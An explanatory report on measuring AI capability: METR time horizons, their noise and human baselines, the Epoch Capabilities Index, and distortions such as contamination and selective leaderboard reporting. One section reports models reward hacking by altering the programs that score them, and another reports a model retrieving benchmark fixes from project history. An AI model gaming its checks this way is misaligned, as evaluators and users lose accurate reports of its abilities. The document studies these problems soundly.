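Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They attributed the increase mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

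An exponential curve, in which the horizon grows by the same factor in each period, fitted those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. The lack of any sign of slowing is a good reason not to claim that a slowdown has begun, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

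In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. The number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new set, compared with 109 on the old one. Some individual models' horizons also changed, with GPT-5's rising from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours.

Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. By April 2026, as Lee reports, the chart included these values:

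| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On 20 November 2026, METR published the next version of its time horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according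 to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Those figures are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the earlier series. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 13-fold between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 3.7 doublings in 13 months, or one every three and a half months. Both press accounts give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but the figure in the 2025 paper was seven months.

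Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold, one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The November figure of about 110 days is longer than January's 89 and almost the same as the 109 that METR got from its original tasks. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because the tasks and models differ between versions, but it does suggest that the 89-day figure was less certain than it looked.

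### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein as writing that when the organisation calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times over eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few clear failures, the data did little to constrain the upper end of the curve.

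An estimated time horizon can depend heavily on one task. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks available are five that take 16 hours each. If it passes two of the five, a logistic curve through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 8.5 hours. If it passes three, the horizon is about 50 hours.

Earlier versions had the same weakness at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours because there were only six of them, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic had reason to be careful about teaching its model to hack. The essay also warns that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, since HCAST's documentation describes the tasks. The larger task set in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the noise for a while, lowering the upper limit for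 Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes a lot of labor. Having three people attempt each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail and give no usable time. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

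The growth rate is less sensitive to measurement uncertainty than the horizons themselves. Horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Replacing 12 hours with either end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 or 66 hours, changes the doubling time to about 5.5 or 3.5 months. This twelvefold uncertainty therefore doesn't change the conclusion that horizons have grown exponentially, but it could hide a recent acceleration or slowdown.

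### Scoring a model that cheats

Models sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by altering the program that scores their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several human reviewers then decide how to score the suspicious runs.

METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That difference is more than four and a half doublings, which would take a year and a half at one doubling every four months.

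No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats is fully satisfactory. Counting a cheated run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Leaving cheated runs out skews the sample toward easier runs if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. For someone who needs the work done, counting cheated runs as failures is the right choice. To find out what the model can do, evaluators would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

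### Do models fail at a constant rate?

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. Toby Ord offers a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Perhaps a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is the p^n rule again, with minutes in place of steps:

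P = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. If h is the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% horizon), the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. If Ord's model is right, every system's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

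The published pairs of horizons fall short of that. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR puts the 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
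| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

With a constant failure rate, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. But its risk of failure varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length carried the same risk, as the simple half-life model implies, GPT-5 would have passed all six runs or failed all six on only about 3% to 7% of those tasks.

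A modified half-life model fits better. If half the tasks suit the AI system and have a half-life of eight hours, while the other half don't and have a half-life of 30 minutes, the 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, almost exactly o3's figures. The system fails many of the unsuitable tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the suitable tasks keep its overall success rate from falling quickly as tasks get longer.

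The choice of curve matters most for tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 would have about a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task if its failure rate were constant, compared with 26% on the logistic curve through its two horizons. The uneven results matter more to users than either curve, because asking again won't help with a task that the model always fails.

### Human time and the 50% bar

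In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care METR took with its tasks. One task is to write a payment-processing program that handles time zones and currency conversions. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the task took people nearly 24 hours on average. But Marcus considers the graph's premise flawed, because the time a person needs to solve a problem may not indicate how hard it is for a machine. He particularly criticizes people on social media who used the graph to predict that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour.

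Human time is a fairly good guide to what models find difficult within METR's set of tasks, which partly answers the objection to using it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, found that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, although the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Marcus has a strong case outside that set. Many computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that took people under half an hour were hard for models. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on a 12-hour task of another kind.

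Marcus also questions the use of tasks that a model gets right only half the time. A payment system that works half the time is useless unless someone can spot the failures. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are several times shorter but have grown at a similar rate. Many users would want 99% reliability, but METR says it can't measure 99% horizons accurately without many more tasks, which would also have to be very short.

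The worked example above shows how unreliable an estimate of a 99% horizon would be. The model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at about 25 seconds. A constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would put it at three and a half minutes. If 2% of the tasks were impossible as written, no model could reach 99% at any length. Models are easiest to compare at their 50% horizons, but those don't show when someone could rely on a model.

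### The people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small, biased sample of people drawn from its own peers. The people METR timed are unusual, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

If ordinary programmers took twice as long on every task as the programmers sampled, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time wouldn't change, because the horizons of old and new models would increase by the same factor. A biased sample affects the trend only if the bias differs between short and long tasks.

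*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

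METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. Someone who gives up after ten hours contributes no time, so the average reflects the faster people and the task looks shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The reanalysis couldn't test one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, its times for long tasks would be too short compared with its times for easy ones, and it would have understated the pace of progress. For example, if a typical professional would have needed 24 hours for the tasks that took METR's people 12, the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 4.1. On the evidence so far, Witkin's objection weakens claims about a particular model's horizon much more than it weakens the trend.

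### How realistic the tasks are

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are too artificial, and he draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to grade every answer, which mostly excludes open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

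METR agrees with much of this. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It also warns that its human times come from outsiders, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often need far less time. According to Naam, METR has estimated that this gap could be as much as tenfold, in which case a 12-hour horizon might correspond to little more than an hour of an experienced insider's work.

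Results from real work are lower. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on research tasks inside OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on its own two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

Witkin is right that the graph can't show when AI will be able to do whole jobs, but "almost nothing" is an overstatement. The trend is good evidence that models can solve much longer problems of a familiar kind, software problems with a clear test of success, though it doesn't show that they have learned to do a different kind of work.

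### Tasks that take weeks or months

Length is harder to define for the longest tasks. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, because each repair can reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that longer projects are easier to divide into shorter tasks. Nobody could sensibly divide the repair of a single bug among several people. A one-day project, such as a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, although its parts keep affecting one another. A month's work often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always needs them. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that could reliably do 80-hour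 tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies of the model assigning work to others.

One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. By that measure, a project that is easily split among many people would be much shorter than one that depends on a single long chain of thought.

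Cotra doubts that dividing the work will solve the problem completely. People on a large project do better when they understand the whole project, and much of that understanding never gets into the written assignments. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without this understanding to complete it might itself be a two-month task.

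## Can many tests be combined into one scale of capability?

METR's tasks are mostly software work, and they are becoming too easy for the best models. Other benchmarks cover many more subjects, but each one can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday language understanding. Neither benchmark shows which model in its pair is better, and a score of 10% on a new test can't be compared with 90% on the test it replaced. A capability index is meant to solve this problem by estimating one number per model from its results on many benchmarks.

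### How overlapping results make a scale

Examination boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version for AI, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

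expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same kind of logistic curve that METR fits to task length. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. It is steep when all the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer nearly all of them, and shallow when the questions range from easy to very hard.

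Suppose two benchmarks, Old and New, both have a slope of 1, and three models have these results:

| Model | Score on Old | Score on New |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 95% | 12% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

With a slope of 1, the log-odds of a score equal C − D. The log-odds of these four scores are about 0, 3, −2 and 1. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so we can set Old's difficulty to 0. Then X has a capability of 0 and Y has a capability of 3. Y's log-odds on New are −2, so New has a difficulty of 5. Z's log-odds on New are 1, so Z has a capability of 6.

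X and Z never took the same test, but the scale puts them 6 units apart, with Y halfway between. It also predicts the missing scores, about 0.7% for X on New and about 99.8% for Z on Old. On Old alone, the gain would be 45 percentage points from X to Y but less than 5 from Y to Z, although the two steps are the same size on the combined scale.

The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If a better harness had raised Y's score on New from 12% to 27%, New's difficulty would be 4 and Z's capability 5. The comparison also depends on the tests' slopes. If Y's score were still 12% but New had a slope of 2, New's difficulty would be 4 and Z's capability 4.5. Four scores aren't enough to estimate the slopes as well, so a real index needs many models that have taken many of the same tests.

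### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. After leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. To fix the units, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

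On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The calculation didn't use release dates or training compute, but the capability of the best models still rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them. Near the bottom of the curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. On a 100-question test with a slope of 1, going from one right answer to two takes a capability increase of 0.7 units, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

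Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks and uses a different scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, or about 0.04 units on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper. A ten-point gain would raise a score of 50% to about 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to nearly 90% on one with a slope of 5.

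Epoch AI warns that a single ECI value is meaningless without another to compare it with. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, because Epoch could have set the two reference models at 30 and 50 instead. Individual values are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is as wide as about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

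According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch puts the growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At those rates, the best score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 166 to 169 by October 2026.

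Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested the speed-up in another way. It fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve to part of the record, then compared how well each predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

Epoch has since changed how it estimates uncertainty. In the original paper, the error bars showed how far a value could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, which isn't a probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a replacement that gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Direct comparison helps because two models tested on the same benchmarks share some errors. If Epoch has set a benchmark's difficulty too high, both models' values will be too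 high, but the gap between them may still be about right.

Anthropic and METR have also built capability indices for their own use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Kinniment and colleagues included METR's index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons in their November 2026 update.

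### One ability or several?

A single number is a fair summary only if models that do better on one kind of test usually do better on the others, and for the most part they do. Ho and colleagues compared the scores implied by their fitted scale with the actual scores using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score. The mean R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. However, they had used the same scores to build the scale, so this was an easier test than predicting results on a new benchmark.

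Part of the agreement may also come from combining old and new models. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged two to twelve, because both increase with age, but height is almost no guide to vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Models released over several years are like the mixed-age group, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. An index can therefore separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 very well and still be a poor guide to choosing between two models released in the same month. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four months of progress.

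Differences in specialisation are easier to see among models of similar capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on work with images.

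An average can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model scores 88% on code and 50% on images, and another scores the reverse. If the two benchmarks are equally difficult, the index will give both models the same value and predict about 69% for each of them on each test. All four predictions are off by 19 percentage points, and someone who needs a model for reading X-rays can't tell from the index which one to use.

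Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis, which searches for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a related analysis of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These benchmarks measure behaviour more than capability, so the result doesn't show how many factors capability has. But it does show how averaging can mislead. A developer could raise a combined safety score by making a model refuse more, without making it any more truthful.

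The case for measuring capability with several factors is stronger when the scale includes people as well as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes human results and finds that a single scale of difficulty fails, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It gives each test-taker four abilities instead. In the usual form of such a statistical model, the expected score depends on a weighted sum of the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

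With the 18 demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, a surplus on one doesn't make up for a shortfall on another. That seems right for a task such as repairing a machine from a diagram, where writing well won't help a model that misreads the diagram. A weighted sum seems better for an exam with separate sections, where a candidate can make up marks lost in algebra by doing well in geometry.

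Each added scale needs a clear meaning, but a benchmark's name may not show what it measures. A mathematics test with long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the correlations among 56 benchmarks, since two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyzes individual questions, because one benchmark can contain several kinds.

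Whether a single number or a profile of scores is better depends partly on what it is meant to predict. Ho and colleagues tested their index on METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the horizons of the remaining 40%, with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the same value for every model, although it tests software work. This is fairly good evidence that the index measures something broader than any one test. But horizons and capabilities have both risen over time, so a model's release date would probably also have predicted its horizon quite well.

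Zhou and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, which is a harder task. They report that their profiles did better than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns a model's average performance and the other concerns single answers. One number loses little information when the aim is to track progress from one generation of models to the next, but a profile is more useful for deciding whether a model can do a particular job. Using a profile this way requires first working out what the job demands.

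### Are equal steps equal gains?

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores alone can't establish this, because they show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the formula that turns scores into capabilities.

The logistic formula uses a sensible convention, rather than a finding about AI, to space the scale so that equal steps in C multiply the odds of a right answer by equal amounts. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes about the same increase in C as raising it from 90% to 93%.

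The same formula can be written on another scale. Let S = e^C be a model's strength and T = e^D a benchmark's toughness. Then

expected score = S^a / (S^a + T^a)

This gives exactly the same predictions as before. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and its capability C rises by 1 each time. The last column of the table gives the score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1:

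| Year | C | Gain in C | S | Gain in S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 1.0 | | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 54.6 | 34.5 | 88% |

Progress is steady when measured by C, accelerates sharply when measured by S, and slows when measured by the square root of C, which takes the values 0, 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because all three put the models in the same order and predict the same scores once the formula is rewritten for each scale.

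The straight line that Ho and colleagues found therefore results partly from their choice of scale. It's still informative, because the data could have formed a curve or no clear pattern on that scale, but it doesn't show that AI is improving by the same amount every year in a sense that doesn't depend on the scale.

Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one company's best model reaches a level in June that a rival's reached in January, the company is five months behind, whether the chart shows C, S or the square root of C. So claims about who leads, and by how many months, are safer than claims that one model is a bigger advance than another.

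The speed-up that Epoch dates to April 2024 is harder to judge. It could be an artifact if the scale is stretched just above the level the best models had reached by then, so that the same real progress covers more points. Comparing developers could test this, because a stretched scale would make each one seem to speed up when it reached that level, whatever the date. If developers at different levels all sped up at about the same date, the scale couldn't be the cause.

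METR's time horizon provides some independent support. Epoch found that growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024, though by 40% in October, compared with 90% in April for the combined scale. The support is limited because test designers tend to choose tasks that separate current models, and a change in how they choose tasks could distort both measures in the same way.

### Task length as an outside anchor

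The best answer to the objection about scale is to tie the index to something with units of its own. Task length is the obvious candidate, since eight hours is twice four hours whatever formula a statistician prefers. From their fitted line, Ho and colleagues derived a conversion from capability to time horizon:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The result appears to be in minutes, since the formula then comes close to METR's April 2026 values for three familiar models:

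| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The average yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is one doubling about every four months. Forecasters use a similar rule for the ECI, which Naam gives as about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and a ten-point gain means that the model can complete tasks about four times as long at the same success rate.

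Even with the anchor, whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the units. The horizon curves steeply upwards when charted in hours but is nearly straight when charted in doublings. Choosing between the units means deciding whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from one week to two, and people can reasonably answer differently depending on what they want the model for.

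Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder for models to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* combined item response theory with a flexible curve, so that a task's difficulty for AI didn't have to rise evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. If the finding is right, the usual chart overstates progress in those years compared with progress since, and correcting it would make the recent acceleration look larger.

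An anchor is also only as reliable as the tasks it is based on. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but METR's original tasks gave no reliable measurements in that range. Naam compared horizons inferred from the ECI with results from research work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. At five points per doubling, a 33-fold gap equals about 25 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress. Even a full tenfold correction for METR's use of outsiders would leave the inferred horizons three to four times too long, a gap of roughly nine or ten points.

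## When does a higher score not mean higher capability?

Combining many tests averages out errors specific to one test, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. If the training data includes questions from many tests, or developers train models for those tests' formats, the scores rise together, and so does any index built on them. Other errors lower scores, so whether capability has grown faster or slower than the scores depends on the size of each kind of error.

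### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, usually happens by accident. Researchers publish a benchmark online, other people copy and discuss it, and developers collect those pages along with billions of others. A model trained on them may recall the answer to a question it couldn't otherwise solve.

One way to measure the effect is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. Their new set, GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems that people wrote without help from AI. It matches GSM8k in features such as the number of steps and the share of people who get the answer right, so a model that can do the arithmetic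 should score about the same on both.

The worst drops on the new set were about 8 percentage points. Several model families did worse at almost every size, but the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. An error of 8 points can change the order of models on a leaderboard, but it is much too small to explain the progress from models that failed most such problems to models that solve nearly all of them.

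Matched questions are slow to produce when each task takes an engineer hours. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI researchers instead tested whether models could recall the answers to the benchmark's 500 open-source software bugs. The researchers gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to draw details out of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Given only a task's ID, Google's model produced the fix down to the line numbers.

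Reciting a fix shows that a model has seen it, but the model might have solved the task anyway. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is better evidence that recall raised scores. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter, edit_only, that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a test of 500, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have solved some of the 31 too, so recall may not explain the whole rise, but a gain of that size is weak evidence of better programming.

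A model can also look up the answer during the test. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind, takes its tasks from the history of software projects, which also contains the fixes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

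The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points (63% of 87.1), but the model lost only 14 without them, so it could apparently have produced about three quarters of them itself. The 14 points may even overstate the inflation, since restricting the web also cuts off manuals that a programmer would legitimately consult.

### Training for the test

Even if no test questions have leaked, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on thousands of practice questions in the same format. Few people would call this cheating, but it makes two models hard to compare if one has had much more practice than the other.

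Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave dozens of open models the same task-relevant training before testing them on benchmarks that included MMLU and GSM8k. Newer models had scored higher than older ones trained with similar amounts of computation, but most of that lead disappeared after this training. The result concerns fairly small models from before mid-2024, and it doesn't apply to gains from using more computation.

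Whether such practice inflates a score depends on what someone concludes from the score. A model trained on thousands of software bugs gets better at fixing them, so its score fairly measures that skill. The same score would mislead a manager who took it as evidence that the model could design a new product.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A few large developers were able to test many private versions of a model and publish only the rating of the best. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4.

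Choosing the best of several noisy results raises the published score even if every version is equally good. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 10 equal versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. In practice some versions are better, so part of the winner's lead is real. Votes cast after release will gradually reduce the part due to luck.

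Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more of the site's voting data than others. In one experiment, training a model on such data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test with similar questions. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. An outsider can't detect selective reporting from the published score, because the evidence is in the results the developer left out. To address this, developers can disclose how many versions they tested, or someone else can retest the released model on new questions.

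### Tasks with broken marking

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to correct flaws in an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from that benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI's researchers took the 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138 tasks.

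In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that were not in the problem description. One set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, so any fix that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

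The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, and comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved every other task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the best models, at 80.9%, had little room left to improve without passing faulty tasks. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but would miss tests that accept bad fixes.

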